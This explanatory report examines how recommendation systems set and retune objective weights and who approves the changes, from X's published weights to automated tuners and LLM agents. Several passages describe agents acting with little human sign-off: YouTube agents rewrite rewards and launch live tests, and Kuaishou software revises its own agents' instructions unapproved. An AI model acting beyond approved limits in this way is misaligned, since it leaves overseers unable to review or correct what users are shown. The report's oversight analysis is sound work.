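# Who should authorize changes to objective weights in continuously updating decision systems

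## What is an objective weight, and what happens when one changes?

Companies that run feeds, online shops and pricing engines use software to choose among many options, such as which post to show next or what price to ask. They usually want the choice to serve several conflicting goals. The operator of a feed, for example, may want users to stay longer and also to leave in a good mood. The common solution is to give each option a single score. The system estimates how well the option serves each goal, multiplies each estimate by that goal's *objective weight*, a number that sets how much the goal counts, and adds up the results.

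Operators often change these weights while the system is running. After Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms tweak their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. Engineers make some of these changes by hand, and in some companies numerical optimizers or AI agents now make others. Editing one line can reorder what millions of people see within hours, and nobody has to approve the edit unless the company requires it.

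### The weighted sum

For a feed, the score of one item for one user is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a prediction about this user and this item, usually the probability of some action such as a like. Each w is the objective weight on that action. The main academic study of how to set these numbers, by Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quotes TikTok's version from leaked documents. It comes to

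like weight × P(like) + comment weight × P(comment) + playtime weight × E[playtime] + play weight × P(play)

where P stands for probability and E[playtime] for the expected viewing time.

Take two posts and only two goals, likes and comments. Post A has a 0.10 predicted chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has 0.04 and 0.03. Keep the like weight at 1 and vary the comment weight:

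| Comment weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | tie |
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | B |

The posts and the user are the same in every row. The order flips at 3 because A's lead on likes (0.06) is three times B's lead on comments (0.02). For this pair, moving the weight from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the order, but moving it from 4 to 40 does not. A rule that defines *material* changes, those significant enough to require review or approval, only by the size of the edit will therefore misclassify some edits. The effect of an edit depends on how many pairs of items are close to the weight at which their order flips, which a settings file doesn't show.

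X offers the best public look at real objective weights. In early 2026 X described its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, but the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the code X published that January appeared to leave out the weights. A much larger release in August 2026 included them. According to Social Media Today, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a share by copied link 20, while a block counted −31, a tap on "not interested" −43, a mute −59 and a report −234. Outsiders cannot confirm that the live system uses these numbers, and several readers raised this doubt in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

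As *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the code, explains, the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't count past likes or reports. People misread the list almost at once, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance that a viewer will report a post, the report term subtracts 0.234 from the score, slightly more than the 0.2 that a 40% chance of a like adds.

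Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the order of posts, so in a plain weighted sum only the ratios between weights matter. A reviewer who sees a change to only one weight can therefore misjudge its effect, as X's later edits show. Peter Mick, a user who reads each public release with the help of an AI model, traced the "not interested" weight in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December 2026, in four steps. The penalty grew by 29% relative to a share by direct message, whose weight was still 5. But he puts the like weight at 0.708 by December, up from 0.5 in August, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

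### Parameters, constraints and north-star metrics

Engineers also use the word "weight" for a *model parameter*, a number that a prediction model learns from data to forecast what the user will do. An objective weight instead sets how much the operator values each predicted action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes X's design, in which a model named Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post and a separate ranking layer multiplies them by objective weights from a configuration file. Retraining the model changes its parameters and can reorder the feed even if every objective weight stays the same. For example, if retraining raised post B's predicted chance of a comment from 0.03 to 0.05, B would outscore A by 0.14 to 0.12 at the original weights of 1 and 2.

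A *constraint* is a limit that a high score cannot override. X's visibility system, which runs alongside its ranking, can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, regardless of its score. It applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author.

Some settings fall between the two. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and it applies a lower multiplier to each further post by the same author, down to a minimum of 0.25. These multipliers are not part of the sum, but they affect which posts rank highest. They are one reason a goal's *effective weight*, its influence on live decisions, can differ from its *configured weight*, the value in the settings. *Production Ranking Systems* (Iqbal, Subedi and Aryafar, 2019), a review by engineers at the retailer Overstock, warns that specialists in one layer of a system may treat the other layers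 as black boxes and make improvements to their own that hurt the whole system.

The *north-star metric* is the slow, high-level measure that a company treats as success, such as long-term user satisfaction. It seldom appears in the formula, because nobody can measure long-term satisfaction with a single post in the fraction of a second that ranking takes, so the formula uses likes and replies instead. To find out whether new weights help, a team normally runs an *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with the rest. The team may also watch *guardrail metrics*, measures that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves others.

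### Why choosing a weight is partly a value judgment

Employees, typically from both product and engineering teams, choose the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment, with few guidelines. Milli and colleagues studied this decision and worked out how far the right weights follow from the data.

Their model has one user and two competing producers, one of whom makes the item that the user would value more on reflection. The platform's prediction for each behavior is the sum of the item's true value, a bias specific to that behavior, random error, and the producer's effort to manipulate it. Behaviors can differ in three ways. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the behavior is on the better item than on the worse one. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, since people click on many things they end up not valuing. *Noisiness* is the variance of the prediction,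 which tends to be high where data are scarce. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for a producer to inflate the behavior, for example with a clickbait title.

For users, the best weight on a behavior is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance. A signal that is twice as faithful as another but has four times the variance should get half the weight. The best weight for users does not depend on strategy-robustness, because in equilibrium both producers put the same effort into gaming the score. Their efforts cancel out, and the better item wins as often as it would without gaming. This would no longer hold if the effort also improved the content. The effort is still wasted for the producers, so the weights that suit them best favor behaviors that are hard to game.

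So the same signals and data yield two "best" sets of weights, one for users and one for producers, and these can differ greatly. Both can be calculated, but someone has to decide whose welfare counts.

Defining "value" requires a second judgment, as the paper's test on Facebook data shows. Milli and colleagues used about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. They stipulated that a "love" was worth one unit of value to the user, and that every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They then set weights using each month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. Their formula delivered more of this value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's actual weights at the time, which gave each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The top links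 also contained less misinformation and came from better-rated sites, though the formula was not designed to achieve either.

The result is good evidence that ignoring noise makes the ranking worse. It is weaker evidence that users would have been better off, because the test re-ranked old data, nobody saw the resulting feeds, and producers had no chance to adapt. The paper calls its choice of "love" as the anchor illustrative, and a company that anchored on survey answers or purchases would get different weights from the same equation.

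Later research has mostly tested value-faithfulness, and engagement signals have done poorly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed in a preregistered audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side.

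Replies look especially doubtful as a sign of what users value. Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X's algorithm amplifies engaging content that is out of line with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic human values, then scored the posts in each user's algorithmic and "Following" feeds against that user's answers (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more of the same. They have not yet tested this mechanism causally. If they are right, a single weight on replies affects groups of users differently, and an A/B test that averages over all users could hide the difference.

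Other researchers have let users determine the weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked feeds by weights on values that users had reported in a survey, but cautioned that what people value may differ from what they want in a feed. Its tool also re-ranked only posts that X's own algorithm had already picked, so the platform's engagement weights were applied before the user's. In *Alexandria* (2025), participants put weights between −1 and 1 on a library of values. Those offered only one set of values used it, but those offered the full library mostly gave the same values less weight. What people say they want therefore depends partly on which goals they are offered. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished what draws engagement from what a feed ought to prioritize, and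 they treated curation as balancing competing values such as trustworthiness and relevance.

### Six kinds of change

"Changing the weights" covers several acts that need not call for the same approval:

- A new number for an existing weight, like X's successive edits to "not interested".
- A new goal. X added one in July 2026 when it began to favor replies from people the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.
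- A removed goal, which takes a consideration out of the score.
- A moved constraint. X's August code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations.
- A new north-star metric. Facebook's adoption of "Meaningful Social Interactions" in 2018 was a change of this sort, and new weights came with it.
- A change in who may make any of the other five, for instance when a company lets an optimizer set a number that a product manager used to set.

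These kinds of change are hard to tell apart, mostly when a weight moves to or from zero. X's August code had a term for whether a viewer lingered on a post at all, with a weight of 0.0. By Mick's reading, the December code had a term for finishing a video, also weighted at zero so far. Raising such a weight above zero adds a goal, and cutting an active weight to zero removes one, yet in the settings file each looks like a new number for an existing weight. A rule that classifies changes by which line was edited will let new goals through as routine tuning.

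### Change control

*Change control* is the procedure that takes a change from proposal through review, approval and deployment to, if needed, reversal. A proposer says what should change and why. An approver gives or withholds *sign-off*, a recorded approval by a named person with the authority to refuse. The record includes the old value, the new one, the reason and the names, and *rollback* restores the old value if the change goes badly. *Separation of duties* means that the proposer cannot also be the approver. X's August release split these roles in an unusual way. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider code changes from the public, so anyone may propose a change and X's staff decide whether to accept it. Many IT departments also sort changes by urgency and risk. An approver clears routine changes in advance as a class, for example any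 move of a weight within an *approved range*. Normal changes are reviewed one at a time, and emergency changes go live at once and are reviewed afterwards. In systems that learn from their own users, rollback restores the number, but the training data may already include replies and clicks that people gave under the other setting.

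## How do live systems retune their own weights?

Engineers at LinkedIn used to launch several copies of a feed model, each with a different weight on clicks, wait for A/B results, and start over if no copy struck the right balance. They had to repeat this when a new feature or content type upset the balance, Varela and Li explain in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking*. Even retraining the model could shift the best weight, because training has random components.

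Numerical methods now do much of the weight tuning. People who once picked the numbers now set a target, a definition of success or the limits of a search.

### Bayesian optimization

A/B tests of new weights are slow, and Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) gives their length as a week or longer. Bayesian optimization reduces the number of tests needed by using the results so far to choose the next setting to try.

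LinkedIn described its version in a conference paper the same year, which The Morning Paper's *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018) summarizes. The feed's score combined three predictions: that the member would like, comment or share ("viral actions"), that the member would be active on the feed, and that the member would apply for a job. The weight on viral actions stayed fixed, which left two weights to tune. The search runs as follows:

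1. The system gives different members different weight settings. It assigns them by member ID, so that a member's feed doesn't jump around when the page reloads.
2. Once an hour, it calculates how each metric did under each setting.
3. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results. The model estimates each metric at every possible setting, including untried ones, and how uncertain each estimate is.
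4. It draws many random curves that are consistent with the data and finds the best setting on each. The more often a setting comes out best, the more members receive it in the next round.
5. It repeats the cycle until one setting clearly wins.

The system also tries some settings at random. In one run shown in the LinkedIn paper, the search seemed to be settling after about 15 rounds, but then a single random trial pointed to a better region. By round 30 the answer was stable. LinkedIn reported that a setting the algorithm found in 36 hours gave better trade-offs than the best one from seven days of tuning by hand.

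In the talk *Rise of the Machines: Removing the Human-in-the-loop*, LinkedIn engineers Gupta and Ouyang (2020) presented the same approach for notifications and listed ads and the feed among its other uses. Their slides show that people had decided beforehand to maximize the number of sessions while keeping clicks above a floor and the number of notifications below a cap. They had set the floor and cap to allow "a small drop". In the feed, the corresponding rule was that no other metric could fall by more than 1%.

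Such a limit needs a fixed reference point. If a company measures each 1% drop against the version that is live at the time, ten retunings in a row could lower a metric by almost 10% without any of them breaking the rule.

Varela and Li's account of a later LinkedIn tool shows a different way the goal can shift. They aimed to maximize "contributions" (likes, comments and shares) without letting clicks fall below the current model's level. They first tested 31 click weights in the range engineers had used before, and saw mostly noise in the contributions. Testing fewer weights over a wider range revealed a clear trend. A second phase, in which the algorithm focused on the promising weights, then obscured the trend again. Clicks per feed visit could change by 12% from one day to the next, so results from different days were not comparable.

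The team dropped the second phase and then removed contributions from the calculation. Raising the click weight increases clicks and reduces contributions, so the best weight is the lowest one that keeps clicks at the baseline. The tool could therefore match clicks to the baseline and ignore contributions, which were too noisy to measure on limited traffic. An engineer now starts the tool with a script. It tests ten weights on 5% of traffic, and after two days the system serves a single weight. The manual process could take five days and use 10% of traffic.

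The shortcut works as long as contributions fall when the click weight rises, but the tool no longer checks whether they do. A manager who had signed off on "maximize contributions" would now be responsible for a system that measures only clicks. The engineers had a good statistical reason for the change, but it still altered the optimizer's objective.

LinkedIn has since replaced its ranking model. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model that still feeds its predictions into a weighted objective function, but doesn't explain how LinkedIn now sets the weights. LinkedIn updates its feed models daily, so the best weight may change from day to day. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) keeps the live experiments but uses an LLM agent to propose the settings.

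### Constraint multipliers

Some goals are easier to state as a target than as a weight. A product manager may have no idea how many likes should offset one hidden post, but may be sure that users should hide no more than 1% of the posts they see. A *constraint multiplier* is a weight that software raises while the system misses such a target and lowers once the system does better than the target. The usual rule, which *LWGR* (2026) applies to the training of a recommendation model, is

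new weight = old weight + step size × (observed rate − target rate)

with the weight never going below zero. Suppose the target for hidden posts is 1%, the step size is 50 and the penalty weight on a predicted hide starts at 4. If users hide 3% of posts, the penalty rises by 50 × 0.02 = 1. Further updates might go like this:

| Update | Observed hide rate | Change in penalty | New penalty weight |
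|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | +1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2% | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.2 | 5.3 |

Approving the target is different from approving the weight. Someone who approves a penalty of 5 knows how heavily a likely hide counts against a likely like, but not how many posts users will end up hiding. With the 1% target, the approver knows what hide rate the system will steer toward, but not how many likes and replies it will give up to get there.

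The difference matters most when conditions change. If a designer moves the "hide" button into a submenu, people hide fewer posts, and the observed rate drops below 1%. The penalty then starts to fall, although users dislike the posts as much as before and nobody has edited the target or the weight. If instead the hide rate stays at 1.5% whatever the ranking does, the penalty rises by 0.25 at every update. After 100 updates it is 25 points higher and may dominate the score. A cap on the weight would prevent this, but the system will miss its target once the weight reaches the cap, so someone has to decide in advance whether the cap or the target takes priority.

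The step size also needs an owner. At 500 instead of 50, the first update would have added 10 to the penalty.

Spotify has tested a much faster version. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the weight while the system is still building a list for one user. For example, a list of ten tracks might need at least four by new artists, or 0.4 per position on average. The weight on "new artist" starts at 1. After each track, the system multiplies it by e^(−η(b − 0.4)), where b is 1 if the track was by a new artist and 0 if not, and η is the step size. With η at 0.5, two tracks in a row by familiar artists raise the weight to 1.22 and then 1.49, and a track by a new artist then lowers it to 1.11. In a live A/B test, the method improved the secondary goals by 1.8% without reducing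 user satisfaction. Nobody could approve a weight that changes ten times before a list reaches the user, but a person can review and reject the target of four tracks.

YouTube also lets people set the targets, but it recomputes the weights from scratch on a regular schedule, such as daily. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. For a small share of requests, YouTube shows randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records how users respond. The software then tests many candidate weights on these records. For each candidate, it works out which video in each random pair would have ranked higher and estimates what each secondary metric would have been. It picks the smallest weights that keep every secondary metric at or above its guardrail.

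To test this, the team used a version of the ranking model that they knew would hurt one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a weight set by a person and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The smaller drop is still almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes in this metric. This kind of guardrail keeps a metric near its limit but doesn't guarantee that it stays above it.

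If a metric already meets its guardrail, YouTube's software sets that metric's weight to zero. The goal remains in the guardrail, and the weight may become nonzero again the next day, so an approval rule that flags every move to or from zero would raise constant false alarms. The software also computes separate weights for each experimental model, so reviewing a new model for launch also means reviewing the weights that come with it.

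### Reinforcement learning and learned rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favors the actions with higher rewards. When companies use it to tune a ranking, the action is a set of objective weights, and the software can choose a different set for every user or request.

Pinterest does this on its home feed. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, let the software control the two weights that contribute most to the score, those on saving a Pin and on viewing related Pins. Each can take one of seven preset values, which gives 49 combinations. For 1.25% of requests the system picks a combination at random. From two weeks of these records, a model learns to predict how likely a save and a related-Pin view are under each combination, given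 who the user is and what they have done recently. The system then picks the combination with the highest value of

α × predicted related-Pin views + (1 − α) × predicted saves

People choose α, using a chart of the estimated gains and losses at 25 values to pick some for live tests. Changing α or going back to fixed weights takes one configuration edit and no retraining. α is in effect a higher-level objective weight, because it sets the balance that the 49 combinations are meant to achieve.

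In two-week live tests, an α of 0.17 raised saves by 2.26% and lowered related-Pin views by 0.21%. An α of 0.24 raised saves by 0.66%, related-Pin views by 0.30%, and "successful sessions", a broader measure of engagement, by 0.13%. The software's average weight on related-Pin views was 11.83, compared with a default of 9.1. When the team gave everyone the average weights, saves fell by 0.24%. The benefit therefore comes from varying the weights by context, so a person could not get the same result by approving a single pair of numbers.

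That leaves the chart as the main thing an approver sees, and the chart is less reliable than the paper suggests. Zhou and colleagues at Pinterest report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and actual changes, but each rests on only three values of α. In a second test, they set α separately for three groups of users. For the least active group, the "balanced" setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.12%, but saves fell by 1.42% in the live test. The correlation for this group was still 0.929 because the predicted order of the settings was right, even though the sign was wrong. Saves rose by 0.36% across all users, so an approver who looked only at the total would have seen a success. The team also had a rule to live-test only settings with no predicted loss on either goal, but they tested the 0.17 setting despite predicting a 0.30% loss in related-Pin views.

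Saves and views are easy to count, but an operator can't directly observe something like satisfaction. To reward it, the operator can train a second model, called a *learned reward function*, to estimate it. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied this to search at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. The software sets weights for each user and query. The weights must add up to roughly 1, and each has a minimum and a maximum, which amounts to an approved range. The reward combines engagement, such as clicks and long plays, with estimated satisfaction, and it includes a penalty if an irrelevant video appears among the top results.

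The team defined satisfaction from behavior. If the user rewords the query after seeing the results, satisfaction is zero. Otherwise it is

α × (how soon the user searches again) + (1 − α) × (whether the user searches the next day)

where a faster return counts as more satisfied, after an adjustment for how often that person normally searches. The team set this α to 0.5, because at that value the reward's correlations with its two ingredients had the highest sum. That makes the formula a balanced summary of the two ingredients, but it isn't evidence that either of them measures satisfaction. Someone who comes back quickly may have enjoyed the results, or may just have a habit. A manager who approved the minimum and maximum of every weight would still not have approved this definition, and the definition determines which way the weights move within their ranges.

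Over two months on 10% of search traffic, the new system raised watch time by 0.611% and cut reworded queries by 0.319%, compared with an earlier reinforcement-learning system built for engagement. Kuaishou uses a related method in its shopping search, and *GRADE* (Hong, 2025) reports 1.568% more orders before a full rollout.

Another Kuaishou team removed the list of weights altogether. In *xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each prediction passes through a learned curve that differs from user to user, and a video's score is the sum of the results. A 10% chance of a like might add a lot to the score for one person and little for another. Training pushes the curves to rise, so that a higher predicted chance of a like shouldn't lower a video's score. When a user ends a session, the data go straight into training, and the updated model goes live. In a seven-day test, the system raised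 daily watch time by 0.833%, one of the platform's largest gains that year, and it now serves over 100 million users. A reviewer can't compare old and new weights in this system, but can still approve the list of predictions, the rule that curves should rise, and the choice of watch time as the reward.

### Feedback loops and slow effects

A tuner learns from behavior that its own earlier settings produced. If it raises the weight on comments, users see more posts that provoke comments, and they comment more. The next round of data contains many comments and little information about the quieter posts that the system stopped showing, so the higher weight looks justified. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement-learning system at YouTube that has this feedback loop by design. The system replaced a formula tuned by Bayesian optimization, and each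 version is trained on a small slice of traffic that the version itself has ranked.

The standard way to get the missing comparisons is to show some things at random. YouTube occasionally moves a random video to the top, and Pinterest uses random weights for 1.25% of requests. The software can then learn how users respond to items or weights that it would not have chosen, but some users get settings that no one has judged to be good. Anyone who approves Pinterest's grid approves all 49 combinations for live use, including the worst one.

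A user who has spent months in a feed full of arguments brings the habits formed there to random posts too, so random trials don't undo them. Creators also adapt, but a small experiment can hardly show how. When new weights apply to only 5% of users, creators still get most of their audience under the old ones and have little reason to change what they make. They respond after the full launch, when no untouched group remains for comparison.

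Many tuning experiments are also too short to catch slow effects. LinkedIn's click tuner runs for two days, although Varela and Li note that professionals use the app differently on Fridays than on Wednesdays. In Kuaishou's two-month search test, the gap in next-day return between the new and old systems was still growing toward day 60. A one-week test would have understated this benefit, and it would also understate any harm that built up the same way. Pinterest's method leaves out later effects, since it rewards only what happens within the current request. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the method best suits goals with fast feedback.

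A metric can also mislead because it covers too little of the product. YouTube's system scores a video partly by how much more satisfaction a click on it would bring than leaving the page without clicking, since a user who leaves may well find something good elsewhere on YouTube. When Wu and colleagues removed this comparison as a test, satisfaction from the page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for that page would have had good reason to launch the change. Automatic targets helped keep the same system's secondary goals stable. After YouTube began updating the weights on those goals during training, a model change that had moved one of them by 13.15% moved it by only 1.46%.

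### Where a sign-off could attach

Few of these accounts identify who approves weight changes. At LinkedIn, the engineer who built the model also starts the tuner, and the Pinterest paper refers to "stakeholders" and "decision makers" without identifying them. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from how each method works and may not match what the companies do.

| Method | What moves | How often | What bounds it | Where a sign-off could attach |
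|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization (LinkedIn) | One or two weights for the whole feed | Hourly in the 2018 system; one two-day search per model in the later tool | The search range and limits on losses in other metrics | The goal, the limits, the baseline for measuring losses, and the final weight |
| Constraint multiplier (Spotify) | The weight on a secondary goal | After every item in a list | The target, and a cap if someone sets one | The target, the definition of the metric, the step size and the cap |
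| Recurring recomputation (YouTube's ACT) | The weights on all goals with guardrails | For example, daily | The guardrail levels | Each guardrail level, and how large a miss is tolerable |
| Reinforcement learning on a grid (Pinterest) | Two weights, chosen by context | Every request | 49 preset combinations | The grid, the value of α, and the results for each user group |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward (Kuaishou search) | All weights, by user and query | Every search | A minimum and maximum for each weight | The definition of satisfaction, the balance inside it, and the ranges |
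| Learned scoring function (Kuaishou's xMTF) | The whole scoring rule | After user sessions | Training that favors rising curves | The reward, the list of predictions, and the conditions for automatic release |

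## How much do companies let AI agents change without approval?

The tuners described so far choose from numbers that people specify. An *LLM agent*, a large language model that plans and acts through tools, can also edit code, for example to add a term to a scoring formula or rewrite the reward from which a ranking model learns. In 2026 several companies published accounts of such agents working on live recommendation systems. People still choose the top-level goal in every case, but the companies differ widely in how much an agent may do toward that goal without a person's approval.

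*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that rewrite rewards and start live tests on their own. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that resets parts of a live system every three days but has no control over the objective. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes agents at the Chinese games company NetEase that work on their own only until the end of offline testing, which uses recorded data.

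| | YouTube | Meta's CORAL | NetEase's AutoLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | People list the success metrics in order of importance | The operator sets the objective and the cost budget | Engineers fix the scoring formula and the guardrails |
| What the agents may alter | The ranking model, how it learns, and its reward | How many videos each source may nominate; how much computing each user group gets | Designated model and configuration code |
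| Who starts live tests | An agent | The software, on a three-day cycle | Engineers |
| Who approves full rollout | Engineers, after reviewing the final metrics | The software applies each setting directly, and a person supervises | People, at an internal Launch Review |

### Who can rewrite the goal?

YouTube's *offline agent* runs every day and wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. It works through several personas, which are prompts that give the same language model different specialties and tools. One persona changes how the ranking model learns, and another changes its structure. The *reward persona* edits the training reward, in three steps:

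1. It searches user logs for patterns. For example, it may find that people spend longer watching videos that get shared.
2. It writes a new reward formula based on what it found and trains a ranking model on it.
3. It checks how closely the new model's predictions match a behavior such as long watches.

The last step needs an outside measure because training error can't be used to compare two rewards. A model that predicts only clicks makes smaller errors than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. But whoever picks the outside measure also influences which reward is chosen. If the measure is long watches, rewards that favor long watches will tend to win.

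The reward that came out of this process changed as follows:

old reward = (A + B) × C

new reward = N × (A + B) × C

YouTube has not disclosed what A, B and C stand for. N reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The published code fragment suggests that N is normally 1 and falls as some other quantity grows. Suppose the old formula gave two videos rewards of 10 and 8, and N is 0.7 for the first and 1 for the second. The new rewards are 7 and 8, so the ranking model learns to prefer the second video. Wang and colleagues say that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success". A rule that flags edits to existing weights would miss this change, because every number in the old formula stays the same.

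In live tests, the new reward raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and a metric for the part of YouTube being tested by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%). The agents also tuned four numbers inside the reward, which raised the two metrics by 0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) and 0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%). Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both metrics, and the agents found them in two weeks. Gains of this size are normal for YouTube. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the launches by people in the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the narrower one. The paper doesn't name either metric, so outsiders can't tell what improved.

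NetEase does not let its AI agents change objective weights. Before an agent edits any code, a program checks that the proposal leaves the objectives and the evaluation code alone. Each candidate then gets a score that combines click and watch-time metrics, using weights the engineers have fixed for the session. The program discards any candidate that breaks a guardrail, however high its score.

Locking the evaluation formula doesn't stop an agent from changing weights elsewhere. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improve the model behind search suggestions on a large Meta platform. Engineers set the evaluation to 0.3 times the error in predicting clicks plus 0.7 times the error in predicting what people do after the click, and the agents could not change those two weights. But in one of the changes that helped most, the agents raised the weight on later actions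 in the model's training from 2.5 to 3.0. A training weight affects how accurately the model predicts an action. It doesn't represent how much Meta values the action, but changing it can still reorder the suggestions.

The engineers also had to replace the agents' goal. An earlier version of the agents optimized a measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to easy cases, such as people who already knew what they were looking for and went straight to it. Improvements on that measure did not reliably carry over to live users.

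*Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Pinterest that edits a trained model's parameters directly. The "weights" in the title are these parameters, not objective weights, but one of the edits works like a change to an objective weight. It pushes search results toward recently posted Pins by an amount that depends on a single coefficient. Across the range of values tested offline, the share of fresh Pins in the top ten results went from 2% to 70%. An approval rule that covers only the weights in the scoring formula would not apply to this coefficient.

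In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the goal people set. The agent twice searched the same 2,128 parameters of one Pin-retrieval model. When the goal was to find more of the Pins that users engage with in any way, long clicks on Pins from this model rose by 97% in a live test, and the share of product Pins rose by 148%. When the engineers asked for more saves and set penalties on clicks and products, one resulting version raised saves by 10.7%, while long clicks fell by 24.9% and the product share by 37.8%. A reviewer could have predicted most of this from the two goals, but nobody could have predicted it by reading the 2,128 edited numbers.

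*AgentX* (2026), from Kuaishou, shows how far a formula can move while the stated goal stays the same. The task was to raise watch time without harming the user experience. The agents proposed a signal called post-consumption value, which combines sharing, collecting and replaying a video, and first tested the formula

score = relevance-oriented base score × (1 + β × P)

where P is the new signal and β its weight. Watch time per person rose by only 0.034%, and usage among 18- to 30-year-olds slipped. The second version was

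score = duration-oriented base score × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

In the second formula, the signal counts only above a threshold τ, and its weight β(u) depends on how active the user is. If β is 0.2 and P is 0.5, the first formula adds 10% to the score, while the second, with a threshold of 0.3, adds 4%. Watch time rose by 0.071%. The agents had also changed the base score from relevance to viewing duration, which may matter more than the new signal. Someone who approved "add post-consumption value with a quality threshold" could easily overlook the change to the base score.

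Kuaishou's software also revises the instructions of its own agents. One model uses records of past work to diagnose what went wrong, and another rewrites a single agent's instructions. The old and new versions then perform the same tasks, and a model scores both. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher and a safety check finds that tool limits and human-review requirements are intact. In one case the scoring model misdiagnosed a failure, and the resulting edit cut the score from 3.67 to 1.80 out of 5, so the software rejected it. *AgentX* mentions no human approval of these edits, even though they shape every later proposal that a person has to judge.

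### Who starts a live test?

YouTube's *online agent* starts work after the offline agent has added scored candidates to a shared journal. Each day it ranks the candidates, picks the most promising, trains the models, assigns live traffic and records the results. It also ends tests of candidates that have fallen in the ranking. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The number of experiments rose from roughly 1–10 to roughly 100 a week, and the engineering time per experiment fell from roughly 1–10 hours to zero.

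A live test already changes the system for the people in it. If 100 tests each took 0.5% of users, with no overlap, half the audience would be using versions that no person had individually approved. The agent's prompt includes guardrails, such as a 1% limit on how much a certain metric may rise. But the language model may misread the prompt, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate program that would block a candidate outside the limits.

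In Meta's CORAL, an agent controls the *retrieval budgets* of one video service. Before ranking begins, several sources nominate videos for each user, and each source's budget determines how many it may nominate. Every three days, the agent reviews how well each source's videos performed, along with its own decisions from the last three cycles and their effects. It then proposes new budgets with a short reason for each. An optimizer adjusts the proposal to keep the total within a cost limit. If two sources have 50 slots each and the agent proposes 70 and 40, the optimizer might cut these to 65 and 35. Another tool applies the result to the live system, where it stays until the next cycle.

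The optimizer guarantees that a proposal stays within budget, but not that the proposal is good. The first proposal slightly increased watch time. In the second round, the agent shifted the budgets too aggressively, and an A/B test found no significant effect. After several more cycles, the agent found budgets that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. On a second service, where the agent chose how much computing to use for each group of users, it saved millions of dollars a year without a measurable loss of engagement.

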